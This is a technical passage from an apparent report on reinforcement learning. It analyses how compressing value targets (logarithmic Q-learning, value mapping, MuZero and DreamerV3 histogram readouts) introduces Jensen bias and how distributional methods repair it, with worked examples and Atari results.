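The example with an even chance of 10 or 0 shows why the extra step helps. With the running example h(x) = √(x+1) − 1, an agent whose estimate is already correct at 5 stores it as 1.449. If β_reg = 1, the compressed targets are 2.317 and 0, which average 1.158, so the stored value falls. If β_reg = 0.1, Û is either 5.5 or 4.5. These compress to 1.550 and 1.345, which average 1.447, only 0.002 below the stored value. Compressing before averaging causes little error here because h is nearly straight between 4.5 and 5.5.

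At the other extreme, β_log = 1 makes the stored value equal to h(Û), and inverting the transform gives exactly Û. The method is then ordinary Q-learning with step size β_reg, so in a table it has no advantage over Q-learning without a transform. It becomes useful with a network, where β_log has to be small because a large step for one state would disrupt the values of others. The overall learning speed depends roughly on the product of the two step sizes. On Atari, van Seijen and colleagues used β_reg = 0.1 and β_log = 0.0025, whose product is DQN's default step size of 0.00025.

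Their h is the logarithm c ln(x + γᵏ) + d. The constant c sets the scale of the network's outputs. They set d so that an output of zero corresponds to a chosen starting value, which lets them use standard network initialization. Neither constant affects certainty equivalents, so any distortion comes from the offset γᵏ.

In the Atari agent, with γ = 0.96 and k = 100, the offset was about 0.017. The implementation raised any smaller value to 0.017 instead of adding the offset to each value. This version of h is flat below 0.017, so the agent cannot distinguish a single reward of 1 that is more than 100 steps away from no reward.

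### Separate channels for gains and losses

A logarithm needs positive inputs, so the method as described works only for rewards that are positive or zero. Adding a large constant to every value would fix this, but it would also undo much of the benefit of the logarithm for small values. Van Seijen and colleagues instead split each reward into a gain r⁺ and a loss r⁻, both non-negative, with r = r⁺ − r⁻. The agent learns a separate compressed table for each channel and recombines them in original units:

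Q(s,a) = h⁻¹(Q̃⁺(s,a)) − h⁻¹(Q̃⁻(s,a)).

The agent chooses actions by this recombined value. Subtracting the compressed values directly could rank actions incorrectly. Suppose one action has expected gains of 100 and expected losses of 81, and another has expected gains of 9 and no losses. The first is better, with a net value of 19 compared with 9. With the running example h, the difference between the compressed values is 0.99 for the first action and 2.16 for the second, so the agent would choose the second.

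Both channels must also use the same next action to form their targets, the one with the highest recombined value. Suppose one action in the next state gives gains of 10 and losses of 8, and another gives gains of 3 and no losses. The first is worth 2 and the second is worth 3, so both channels should use the second. If each channel used its own most favourable action instead, the gains channel would use 10 and the losses channel 0, and the agent would value the state at 10, which neither action can achieve.

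### The convergence theorem

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the recombined Q converges to Q* with probability 1, even in random environments, under two conditions. The product β_log × β_reg must lie between 0 and 1, with an infinite sum over time and a finite sum of squares, as is usual for a Q-learning step size. β_reg must also go to zero. For example, β_log can stay at 0.5 while β_reg is 1/n on the nth visit to a state-action pair.

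The proof rewrites the update for each channel in original units:

Q ← Q + β_log β_reg ( U − Q + c ),

where c is the error from averaging on the logarithmic scale. They bound the size of c by

|U − Q| × | ln( 1 + β_reg(Q − U)/(Û + γᵏ) ) |.

As β_reg goes to zero, so does the fraction inside the logarithm, and c does too as long as U − Q stays bounded. Subtracting the losses channel from the gains channel then gives ordinary Q-learning plus an error that vanishes over time.

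The last step uses a lemma from *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000). Earlier versions of the lemma required each update to shrink the remaining error, on average, by at least a fixed factor. This version allows an additional term, as long as it goes to zero. Singh and colleagues needed it for SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but computes its targets using the action the agent takes next, even if that action is exploratory. In SARSA, the additional term comes from exploration and disappears as the agent explores less.

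### Orchestrated value mapping

Fatemi and Tavakoli extend the method to other transforms and to any number of reward channels. A designer writes the reward as a weighted sum,

r = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ_L r_L,

and gives each channel j its own transform h_j. The agent updates every channel with the same two-step rule and acts on

Q(s,a) = λ₁h₁⁻¹(Q̃₁(s,a)) + … + λ_L h_L⁻¹(Q̃_L(s,a)).

Logarithmic Q-learning has two channels with weights 1 and −1, and ordinary Q-learning has one channel with h(x) = x. Channels can also separate rewards by size or source, or they can each estimate the same reward, in which case the agent averages their estimates. The accompanying code, Tavakoli's *Orchestrated Value Mapping* (2022), lets a user combine these options freely, for example by applying a logarithm to gains and no transform to losses.

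The transforms have to satisfy three assumptions over the range of values that the agent encounters:

- Each h_j is continuous and has an inverse. It may be decreasing.
- The size of its slope stays between two positive numbers, m and M.
- It bends in only one direction, so it is either concave or convex.

The third assumption excludes Pohlen and colleagues' function when a single channel contains both gains and losses, because the function is concave for gains and convex for losses. If gains and losses have separate channels, each channel contains only non-negative values, and the assumption no longer excludes the function.

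The error bound in their proof is proportional to M/m − 1, which is zero for a straight line. For the running example between 0 and 10, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.15, so M/m − 1 is about 2.3. For a logarithm with an offset of 0.02 and returns of up to 1,000, it is about 50,000. Fatemi and Tavakoli therefore propose LogLin, a function that is logarithmic up to 1 minus the offset and linear above that, with no sudden change of slope. With the same offset, M/m − 1 is 49 however large the returns are.

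Their theorem also drops the requirement that β_reg go to zero. The product β_log × β_reg must still go to zero, but β_reg can stay constant while β_log decays. The new theorem therefore seems to justify the 2019 Atari agent's use of a constant β_reg of 0.1 throughout training, which the 2019 theorem does not cover.

### The error in the relaxed theorem

The relaxed theorem is false as stated. The counterexample below and the analysis of constant β_reg that follows it are original to this report.

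We can test the relaxed theorem on the earlier even chance of 10 or 0, using one reward channel and the running example h, which satisfies all three assumptions between 0 and 10. If β_reg = 1 and β_log is 1/n on the nth try, the step sizes meet every condition of the theorem, so the learned value should converge to 5. But the stored value is then the average of the compressed outcomes seen so far. By the law of large numbers, it converges to 1.158, which expands to a learned value of 3.66.

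This is the same kind of underestimate that van Seijen and colleagues warned of for logarithms. It arises here because setting β_reg = 1 gives the naive update, without any averaging in original units. The error in Fatemi and Tavakoli's proof comes from moving a term inside a bracket. Their equation 31 amounts to

Q_new = Q + β_log β_reg (U − Q) + e,

and they show correctly that |e| is at most β_log β_reg (M/m − 1)|U − Q|. Their equation 18, which the rest of the proof uses, has e inside the bracket:

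Q_new = Q + β_log β_reg ( U − Q + e ).

Moving e inside requires dividing it by β_log β_reg. The factor cancels, leaving an error of up to (M/m − 1)|U − Q|, which does not shrink as the step sizes fall. Before the division, e shrinks only in proportion to the step size, the same rate at which learning slows, but the proof treats it as shrinking with the square of the step size.

Suppose the estimate is 5, the outcome is 10 and β_reg = 1. The new value falls short of the ordinary Q-learning update by 0.0074 when β_log = 0.01, and by 0.00075 when β_log = 0.001. The error per step is about ten times smaller, but the agent needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, so the total error stays about the same.

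The mistake is easy to repair. Fatemi and Tavakoli first derive a sharper bound that contains the difference 1/h′(Û) − 1/h′(Q), then replace this difference with the largest value it could take anywhere in the range. If β_reg goes to zero, Û approaches Q, and the difference goes to zero because the slope of a differentiable concave or convex function is continuous. After division by β_log β_reg, the remaining error also goes to zero, as the lemma of Singh and colleagues requires. So the theorem holds for all of their transforms and any number of channels once the condition on β_reg is restored.

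There is no sign of a published correction. The abstract on Fatemi and Tavakoli's conference page still includes the claim that their proof relaxes earlier assumptions, and the README for Tavakoli's code, last updated in August 2022, does not mention an error.

### What a constant β_reg learns

If β_reg stays constant and β_log decays, the stored value settles where the average update is zero:

h(Q) = E[ h( Q + β_reg(U − Q) ) ].

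For the even chance of 10 or 0 and the running example h, this equation has an exact solution, Q = 2 + ½√(36 − 25β_reg).

| β_reg | Learned value | Shortfall from 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.66 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 4.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 4.89 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 4.99 | 0.010 |

The shortfall is roughly proportional to β_reg. Two forces act on the stored value. The average pull towards the true mean is proportional to β_reg, while the downward pull from Jensen's inequality depends on the variance of Û and so on β_reg². They balance at a distance from the mean that is proportional to β_reg. Expanding h around Q gives the general rule for small β_reg,

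shortfall ≈ −½ β_reg (h″(μ)/h′(μ)) σ²,

which is β_reg times the small-risk formula for the Jensen gap.

Keeping β_reg at 0.1 therefore improves on the naive update. The agent correctly prefers the gamble to a sure 4 for any β_reg below 0.8. The improvement is larger with the logarithm. With an offset of 0.01, the learned value of the gamble rises from 0.31 at β_reg = 1 to 4.74 at β_reg = 0.1.

No constant β_reg is safe in every environment, though. If h is strictly concave and U is random, Jensen's inequality gives h(Q) < h(Q + β_reg(μ − Q)), so Q is below μ however small β_reg is. The agent then wrongly chooses a sure reward between Q and μ over the random one, such as a sure 4.95 when β_reg = 0.1.

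The rule of proportion also fails for rare, large payoffs. A 1% chance of 200 has a mean of 2. With the running example h, its learned value is 0.28 at β_reg = 1 and 0.91 at β_reg = 0.1, so the agent still prefers a sure 1. With the logarithm and an offset of 0.01, the learned value at β_reg = 0.1 is about 0.02. When the payoff arrives, even a tenth of the distance to 200 is very large compared with an estimate near 2, and h is far from linear over that range. Reducing β_reg to 0.001 raises the learned value under the logarithm to 1.90.

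LogLin does much better on this gamble. At an estimate of 2, a miss gives Û = 1.8 and a win gives Û = 21.8. Both lie on the function's linear part, so the learned value is exactly 2. With an offset of 0.02 and β_reg = 0.1, a gamble whose payoffs are never negative has no one-step bias if its mean is above about 1.09. Below that, a miss takes Û into the logarithmic part and the bias returns.

With separate channels, a concave h makes the agent underestimate losses as well as gains. The earlier action that wins 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise has an expected value of −6.4. With the running example of h in both channels and β_reg = 1, its learned value is +0.83, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. At β_reg = 0.1 the learned value is −4.67, so the agent correctly prefers to do nothing, but it still gambles if the alternative is a sure loss of 5. Leaving the losses channel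 untransformed would remove the optimistic part of this error.

These figures are for a single step. Over many steps the shortfalls accumulate as they do under T_h, and the earlier bound of δ/(1 − γ) still applies, where δ is the largest one-step error. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 100δ, so the accumulation could outweigh the tenfold reduction from setting β_reg to 0.1.

The equation for the learned value resembles the one in *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, where the agent applies a utility function u to the difference U − Q and learns the Q at which E[u(U − Q)] equals a chosen constant. Here the constant is zero and the utility is u(x) = h(Q + β_reg x) − h(Q), which changes with the current estimate. If h is exponential, Q enters only as a positive factor that cancels, which leaves the exponential objective with λ replaced by λβ_reg, so β_reg scales the agent's aversion to risk. With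 λ = 0.1 and β_reg = 0.1, the even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 4.88, compared with 3.80 under the naive update.

Ordinary Q-learning can also be biased when its step size is constant. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) shows that the average of its estimates settles at a distance from Q* proportional to α, apart from smaller terms. This result assumes that the optimal policy is unique and that the agent collects its data with a fixed policy. The bias disappears if α decays, whereas the Jensen bias remains if only β_log decays. In the single-step gamble, ordinary Q-learning with a constant step size does not have this bias, and its estimates fluctuate around 5.

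Zhang and Xie reduce their bias by extrapolation, combining estimates from different step sizes so that the part of the bias proportional to step size cancels. The same method works for β_reg. The even gamble has a learned value of 4.894 at β_reg = 0.1 and 4.784 at β_reg = 0.2. Twice the first minus the second is 5.004, which reduces the error from 0.106 to 0.004. The method needs two sets of values and works well only where the bias is close to proportional to β_reg. For the 1% chance of 200, the same calculation gives 1.16, far below the true mean of 2.

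## Repair by learning the whole distribution of returns

Logarithmic Q-learning stores one compressed number per action, so it reaches the right value only as β_reg falls to zero. An agent can avoid this problem with distributional reinforcement learning, in which it learns how likely each possible return is, not only the mean. It then represents a sure return of 5 differently from an even chance of 10 or 0, although both have mean 5.

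Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built this idea into a deep Q-network. Let Z(s,a) be the random return after taking action a in state s. It obeys a version of the Bellman equation with no mean in it,

Z(s,a) = R + γZ(s′,a*),

where a* is the action with the highest mean return in s′, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. The distribution describes chance in the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. The agent still ranks actions by their means, so its objective is the ordinary expected return.

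### The conjugated operator

Lindenberg and colleagues, whose counterexamples cover T_h, use distributions to repair it. Their conjugated operator applies h to every possible outcome and never averages the compressed outcomes. Let W(s,a) be the random return on the compressed scale. One round of the operator has four steps:

1. For each action in the next state, expand every possible outcome with h⁻¹ and take the mean. Let a* be the action with the highest mean.
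2. Expand each outcome of a*, multiply it by γ and add the reward.
3. Compress each result with h and leave its probability unchanged.
4. Combine the distributions for the different rewards and next states, weighted by how likely each is.

The new W(s,a) therefore has the distribution of h( R + γh⁻¹(W(s′,a*)) ).

With the running example h(x) = √(x+1) − 1, the agent stores the even chance of 10 or 0 as an even chance of 2.317 or 0. Expanding each outcome recovers 10 and 0, whose mean is 5, so the agent correctly prefers the gamble to a sure 4. If an earlier action gives a reward of 3 and leads to this gamble, with γ = 0.9, the expanded targets are 12 and 3, which the agent stores as 2.606 and 1. Expanding these and averaging gives the correct value, 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5.

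Their Proposition 3.2 (Proposition 2 in the published version) shows that this always works. Let Q_k(s,a) be the mean of h⁻¹(W(s,a)) after k rounds. If all the initial outcomes lie in a closed, bounded interval within the range of h, then

Q_k = TQ_{k−1},

where T is the ordinary Bellman operator. The values therefore converge to Q* in every finite MDP for every γ below 1. The function h only has to be continuous with a continuous inverse. Its steepness does not matter, whereas the contraction proof for T_h allowed only tiny values of γ.

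The proof uses the same cancellation between rounds as the deterministic case. The cancellation still holds with randomness because step 3 changes only the outcomes and step 4 changes only their probabilities, so compressing the outcomes before combining the distributions gives the same result as compressing them afterwards. The expanded distributions therefore follow the equation for Z. Their means follow T because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means.

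A single target U gives an unbiased sample from the distribution of h(U), even though it cannot give an unbiased estimate of h(E[U]). The agent can therefore learn that distribution from single samples and compute the mean afterwards.

### C2D

A network cannot store arbitrary distributions, so Lindenberg and colleagues approximate the operator with the conjugated discrete distributions (C2D) algorithm. For each action, the network outputs 32 positions on the compressed scale and a probability for each. After a sampled transition, an older copy of the network supplies the distributions used in steps 1 to 3. The agent then adjusts the current network to bring its prediction closer to the resulting target.

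C2D measures closeness by the squared Cramér distance. If F(w) is the probability of an outcome of at most w, this distance is

∫ ( F_pred(w) − F_target(w) )² dw.

Each try of the even gamble gives a target with all its probability at either 2.317 or 0. If a prediction puts half its probability at each position, its cumulative probability differs from either target's by ½ along the whole interval between them, so its loss is ¼ × 2.317 = 0.58. A prediction with all its probability at the midpoint, 1.158, has a loss of 1.16 for either target. Training therefore favours the even split, from which the agent can recover the mean of 5. Squared error on a single stored number would instead favour the midpoint.

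The function h in C2D is 1.99 times that of Pohlen and colleagues, with a constant of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The factor of 1.99 cancels when the agent expands the outcomes. The positions initially lie between −50 and 50, which corresponds to returns between about −650 and 650. The network learns to widen or narrow this range.

Proposition 3.2 covers the exact operator, not a network with 32 positions, which can still neglect rare payoffs. For example, a 1% chance of 200 has a mean of 2. With the running example h, a network that put all its probability at 0 would value this gamble at 0, but its average loss would be only 0.01² × 13.2 = 0.0013 above the minimum. The training signal for a rare payoff can therefore be weak, even though the best prediction is now the correct one.

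### Undo h, then average

Storing a distribution is not enough to remove the bias, because the agent can still compute the wrong number from it. Let the stored outcomes be x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. For the even gamble, the two possible calculations give:

- **Undo h, then average:** Σ pᵢ h⁻¹(xᵢ) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
- **Average, then undo h:** h⁻¹(Σ pᵢ xᵢ) = h⁻¹(1.158) = 3.66.

Averaging the compressed returns before undoing h gives the certainty equivalent, which is what T_h learns. C2D undoes h before averaging, both when it acts and when it selects a* for a target. The order matters for targets too, because if C2D selected a* by the compressed average, it would choose the sure 4 in the later state and pass the wrong distribution back to earlier states.

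The same rule applies to critics that predict a histogram, which gives a probability for each value in a fixed list. These values are called bins. C51, the agent of Bellemare and colleagues, has 51 equally spaced bins from −10 to 10 and does not compress them. When a target falls between two bins, the agent splits the target's probability between them in proportion to how close each one is. For example, a target of 3.7 puts 0.75 on the bin at 3.6 and 0.25 on the bin at 4, which keeps the average at 3.7.

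*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proves that a tabular version of this method learns the optimal policy, provided that the step sizes are suitable, the optimal policy is unique and targets never leave the range of the bins. The authors point out that splitting a target preserves its mean, and that they could not give the same guarantee if the agent rounded each target to its nearest bin. With C51's bins, rounding would turn targets of 3.5 and 3.7 both into 3.6, so the agent could not tell which was better.

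However, splitting preserves the mean only on the scale where it is done. A critic that splits compressed targets preserves the mean of the compressed values, when it should preserve the mean of the uncompressed returns.

### How MuZero reads its histogram

MuZero is a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. In Atari games, it compresses each reward and value target with Pohlen and colleagues' function h, using 0.001 in place of 0.01, and splits the result between neighbouring integers from −300 to 300. To read out a prediction, the network averages the integers, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and then inverts h (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). This order is biased, as in the learning rule Disco103, so an even chance of 0 or 1,000 reads as about 273 instead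 of 500.

The histogram itself contains enough information for a much better estimate. The following table compares three methods using MuZero's h and integer bins.

| Where the target is split | Readout | Sure 10 | Even chance of 10 or 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed scale (MuZero) | Average, then undo h | 10 | 3.66 |
| Compressed scale | Undo h, then average | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Original units | Undo h, then average | 10 | 5 |

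MuZero's method is exact when the reward is certain, so a test on deterministic targets would not reveal its bias. Changing only the readout removes nearly all of this bias but adds a small one in the other direction. For example, a target of 10 compresses to 2.33, which the agent splits between the bins at 2 and 3. These bins expand to 7.95 and 14.88, and their weighted average is slightly above 10. The excess is at most about a quarter of a point per target, but it can build up as the agent uses its own estimates in new targets. Splitting the target between bins in the original units removes this error too.

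How much the bias affects MuZero depends on where the randomness occurs. The agent adds up ten observed rewards in original units before it compresses a value target. In the earlier game of ten coin tosses, where the true mean return is 50, its value network would learn about 48.6, compared with 46.0 when T_h compresses after every toss. The search also averages values in original units, but it adds predicted rewards along the way, and the agent computes each of these with the biased method. A search that looked ahead through all ten tosses would count 3.66 for each, or 36.6 in total.

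None of this affects MuZero in chess, shogi or Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues use an ordinary squared error on uncompressed results.

### The two readouts of DreamerV3

DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment. It trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which values states, on sequences that the model imagines. It compresses numbers with the symlog function from earlier, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), and expands them with the inverse, symexp:

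symexp(x) = sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1).

Symlog is close to a straight line of slope 1 near zero and close to a logarithm far from zero. Unlike a plain logarithm, it is also defined for negative numbers.

The first preprint of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, from January 2023, uses 255 equally spaced bins from −20 to 20 on the symlog scale. The critic compresses each return, splits it between two bins, averages the bins by their predicted probabilities and applies symexp to the average. For an even chance of 0 or 1,000, the calculation is

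symexp( ½ × 0 + ½ × 6.909 ) = √1001 − 1 = 30.6,

which is about 6% of the true mean.

The April 2024 revision of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* moves the bins instead, applying symexp to each of the equally spaced points so that the bins are close together near zero and far apart for large values. The critic averages these bins directly and gets 500. The revision recommends this method "for potentially stochastic targets, such as rewards or returns" and keeps the symlog squared error for reconstructing observations.

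The critic can average in original units without bringing back the large gradients that compression was meant to prevent. According to the revision, this is because the training loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on the values of the bins. The network only has to output the probability of a bin near 1,000, for example, rather than the number 1,000 itself.

The difference between the versions could change what the agent does. Suppose it can move to a state worth a sure 100 or to one with an even chance of 0 or 1,000, and the gamble resolves after the 16 steps the model imagines, so the actor relies on the critic's estimates. The 2023 critic values the states at 100 and 30.6, so the actor learns to prefer the sure 100. The 2024 critic correctly gives the gamble the higher value.

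For rewards within the 16 steps, the 2023 bias depends on the model's internal state, which the reward predictor takes as input. The predictor uses the same kind of histogram as the critic, but if the state already contains the result of the coin toss, the reward is no longer random and the prediction is exact. Otherwise, the predictor outputs 30.6.

Both ways of averaging are still in use. TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library for PyTorch, includes *SymExpTwoHot*, a histogram with exponentially spaced bins. It splits targets between bins and averages in original units, so it preserves the mean of any target within its range. Splitting on the symlog scale instead would overestimate large targets by up to 0.3%. But PyTorch's documented default value loss for DreamerV3 is the squared difference between symlog of the prediction and symlog of the target. For the even chance of 0 or 1,000,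 this loss is lowest at a prediction of 30.6. Users have to select the histogram option to avoid this bias.

### Errors from bins and their range

The correct readout is more sensitive than the 2023 readout to small errors in the predicted probabilities. DreamerV3's highest bin is about 485 million, so an excess probability of one in a million there raises the value by about 485. With the 2023 readout, the same error raises the average on the symlog scale by only 0.00002. The revision starts training with the critic's output weights at zero, which makes all bins equally likely. Because the bins are symmetric around zero, the initial value is zero. But as training continues, the network has to learn extremely small probabilities for the outermost bins.

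A narrower range avoids this problem but can change which action looks best. C51 lowers every target above 10 to 10, so an even chance of 30 or 0 becomes an even chance of 10 or 0. Its mean falls from 15 to 5, and it looks worse than a sure 6. Capping returns is itself a concave transform, and undoing h first cannot recover the amount above the cap. MuZero's bins reach returns of about 58,700.

Within the range, wide bins distort the shape of a distribution but not its mean, provided the agent splits targets in original units. For a fixed policy, Rowland and colleagues bound the squared Cramér distance between the learned and true distributions by the widest bin spacing divided by 1 − γ. With C51's spacing of 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40. The squared distance between any two distributions on a range of width 20 is at most 20, so this bound does not limit the error in the learned shape.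 An agent that uses only the mean does not need an accurate shape.

Rowland and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal policy only for tables, not neural networks, and only when each update mixes the old distribution with the target. C51 instead takes gradient steps on a different loss, and they leave open whether those steps converge.

Inge, Nordqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Regularization in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, spread each target over several neighbouring bins using smooth curves called B-splines, and prove convergence for evaluating a fixed policy. On equally spaced bins, the standard symmetric B-splines preserve the mean away from the ends of the range, just as splitting between two bins does. On a compressed scale, they would preserve the mean of the compressed values instead. With MuZero's h, integer bins and cubic splines, undoing h before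 averaging would then overestimate each target by about a third of a point, slightly more than the largest error from splitting between two bins.

### Means can converge when distributions do not

Even when the distributions are represented exactly, without bins, they may never converge. Bellemare and colleagues prove that their means converge to Q* at the usual rate, with the largest error shrinking by a factor of γ each round. But the full update is not a contraction under any metric on distributions.

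Their example has a state that leads to a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal probability. For a small positive ε, the gamble is better. Suppose the agent's only mistake is to estimate both outcomes of the gamble 2ε too low. It then chooses the sure 0, and the update assigns the earlier state a return of 0 instead of the gamble's distribution. With no discounting, the average distance between matched outcomes of the estimated and correct distributions grows from 2ε to 1 in a single update, although the error in the earlier state's mean is only ε.

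If ε = 0, the two actions tie, and the earlier state's return distribution can alternate forever. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by choosing the gamble whenever that distribution is currently a sure 0, and the sure 0 otherwise. The distribution then switches every round, but its mean is always 0 and both choices are optimal.

This cannot happen in a finite MDP with γ below 1 and a unique optimal policy. Once the errors in the means are less than half the smallest action gap, the greedy policy stays the same, and the distributions converge to that policy's return distributions. When optimal actions tie, an agent that acts only on means still behaves optimally, but one that also uses the distributions to limit risk may get a different answer from one round to the next.

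## What transforms gain when values are approximated

The repairs in the last two sections remove the Jensen bias but keep the transform, because it helps when a neural network approximates the values. Training a network always leaves some error, but the agent still picks the best action in a state if every error there is smaller than half the action gap. A transform can change where the errors fall so that more states meet this condition. The agent may then choose correctly more often, even though the fixed point of its updates is biased.

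### Errors and uneven action gaps

An agent in a corridor without randomness gets a reward of 1 for stepping out at the left end and no other reward. When the agent is d steps from that reward, moving left is worth γ^(d−1). Moving right adds two steps, so it is worth γ^(d+1). The action gap is γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²), which shrinks exponentially with distance. With γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.19 one step from the reward and 0.0031 at 40 steps. With γ = 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to about a trillionth over the same distance.

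Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that minimizing squared error pushes a network towards similar average errors in all states. Suppose the typical error is 0.01. This is harmless in a state next to the reward, but 40 steps away it is three times the action gap. The network needs to be far more precise in the distant state, yet squared loss penalizes an error of 0.01 equally in both. They offer this only as a possible explanation and say it needs further experiments.

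A logarithm makes the gap the same for every d, since ln γ^(d−1) − ln γ^(d+1) = 2 ln(1/γ). The table compares the logarithm, without its offset, with the running example h(x) = √(x+1) − 1 for γ = 0.9.

| Final reward | Stored value | Gap next to the reward | Gap 40 steps away | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Raw | 0.19 | 0.0031 | 61 |
| 1 | h | 0.069 | 0.0015 | 44 |
| 1 | Logarithm | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
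| 10,000 | Raw | 1,900 | 31 | 61 |
| 10,000 | h | 10.0 | 1.28 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | Logarithm | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

The square root evens out the gaps only when values are large, because h is almost linear near zero. Evidence that a logarithm helps with small, distant rewards therefore does not necessarily apply to Pohlen and colleagues' function.

### The 50-state chain

Van Seijen and colleagues arrived at this explanation while studying why low discount factors work badly with function approximation. Low discount factors can be useful when time is short, as in one of their grid tasks, where an agent has 12 steps to collect several objects. Under the best policy for a high γ, the agent goes for the large object first and runs out of time before reaching the small one. With a low γ, it takes the small one on the way and collects everything.

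The main test is a chain of 50 states with a good exit on the left and a bad one on the right. The agent tries to move left or right, but moves the other way with probability p. Always trying to go left is optimal for every γ. The agent scored 1 if its greedy policy moved left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise.

The agent used a linear model with features that each covered 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states. With a width of 1, the model is a lookup table. With wider features, an update for one state also changes its neighbours' values, although the model had enough overlapping features to represent any set of values exactly. Each sweep updated every state and action, with a step size of 0.001, to remove the effects of exploration. The final score was the average between sweeps 100,000 and 110,000.

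The tabular representation did well at every discount factor. With wider features, the final score dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold, which rose with feature width. Since the model could represent Q* exactly, a lack of capacity cannot explain the failures.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested two common explanations:

- **Low discount factors make action gaps too small.** They multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times as large. If small gaps were the problem, lower discount factors should have started to work.
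- **Low discount factors make gaps too small relative to the values.** They added 100 to every action-value by paying an extra 100(1 − γ) per ordinary step and 100 on exit. The gaps stayed the same but became much smaller relative to the values, so performance should have got worse.

Neither change had a significant effect. Multiplying the rewards cannot change the greedy policy if the linear model's weights start at zero, because after each sweep every weight is 100 times what it would be with the original rewards. The test rules out small gaps as the cause in this model. It is weaker evidence about deep networks, where the size of the targets affects training.

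They then proposed that the problem comes from action gaps differing in size between states. They measured this with κ, the standard deviation of log₁₀ of the action gap across states with a nonzero gap. For a 50-state version of the corridor, κ is about 14.4 × log₁₀(1/γ), which gives 0.06 for γ = 0.99, 0.66 for γ = 0.9 and 4.3 for γ = 0.5. This hypothesis also fits the two failed tests, because neither changed κ. Multiplying rewards by 100 adds 2 to every logarithm, and adding a constant to every value leaves the gaps unchanged.

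The hypothesis was tested by running logarithmic Q-learning on the same chain. This method does part of its averaging in the original units before compressing. The step sizes were β_reg = 0.1 and β_log = 0.01, so that their product matched the earlier step size. With this method, the agent performed well at low discount factors with every feature width.

This supports the hypothesis but does not settle it. The logarithm also changes how quickly small values can grow, since equal steps on its scale multiply the value by equal factors. The gaps were also not all even. In the full chain, κ was small for all discount factors in the channel for gains but not in the channel for losses, yet the agent succeeded. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that avoiding a loss usually requires looking only a few steps ahead, so distant losses need less precision.

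The chain also cannot show whether the Jensen bias causes wrong choices. Trying to go left or right can lead to either neighbour, but trying to go left is more likely to reach the better one. The expected value of h is therefore higher for left under any strictly increasing h, however sharply it bends. In a table, the naive update with β_reg = 1 would rank the actions correctly, although its values would be wrong. Van Seijen and colleagues measured the values in a table on a random chain with p = 0.25 and only a positive reward, and with β_reg = 1 the error never came close to zero. This is direct evidence of bias in the learned values, but the bias does not make the agent choose worse actions on this task.

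### Ape-X DQfD on 42 games

Pohlen and colleagues tested T_h in an agent called Ape-X DQfD. The agent also learned from recordings of an expert human player and used a temporal consistency loss, which penalizes updates that change the value of the next state. They evaluated it on the 42 Atari games for which they had recordings. The table compares Ape-X DQfD with Ape-X DQN, whose distributed training system they built on. Scores are human-normalized, with 0% for random play and 100% for an average human.

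| Agent | Games at or above average human | Median score | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ape-X DQN | 31 of 42 | 421% | 1,770% |
| Ape-X DQfD, standard network | 39 of 42 | 339% | 1,536% |
| Ape-X DQfD, larger network | 40 of 42 | 702% | 2,346% |

With the standard network, Ape-X DQfD reached human level on more games than Ape-X DQN but had a lower median and mean. Its median and mean were higher only with the larger network. Ape-X DQN also had 360 copies of the agent collecting experience, while Ape-X DQfD had 128. These totals therefore cannot show how much T_h contributed.

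An ablation on six games removed one component of the agent at a time. Replacing T_h with the ordinary Bellman operator left training stable but made performance "significantly worse". Removing the temporal consistency loss made performance collapse partway through training. In this agent, then, the transform improved scores, and the temporal consistency loss did more to keep training stable.

The ablation compares compressed targets with raw ones, so it cannot show whether a compression without Jensen bias would have done as well. In a more relevant test, Pohlen and colleagues replaced T_h with Pop-Art, whose linear rescaling has no Jensen bias. The Pop-Art version learned in some games but did significantly worse overall in runs of 40 hours. They suspect this happened because the demonstrations put highly rewarding states into training before Pop-Art had adjusted its scale, in which case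 the result would be specific to agents trained on demonstrations. The result is also weak evidence about nonlinear methods that average before compressing, because they differ from Pop-Art in more than bias.

### Atari with sticky actions

Atari games are close to deterministic, so researchers often add randomness with sticky actions. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent just chose. Three agents that use transforms have been tested on 55 games under this rule.

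LogDQN applies logarithmic Q-learning to a DQN. Van Seijen and colleagues tuned both agents on six games, trying discount factors from 0.84 to 0.99. DQN worked best at 0.99 and LogDQN at 0.96, where they report strong results for LogDQN across the 55 games. They also tried γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, but neither brought any improvement. If uneven gaps were the only obstacle, these much lower discount factors should have worked too. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that other hyperparameters, which were chosen for DQN, did not suit such low values. Their tuning also used an earlier version of LogDQN that lacked the correction for random environments.

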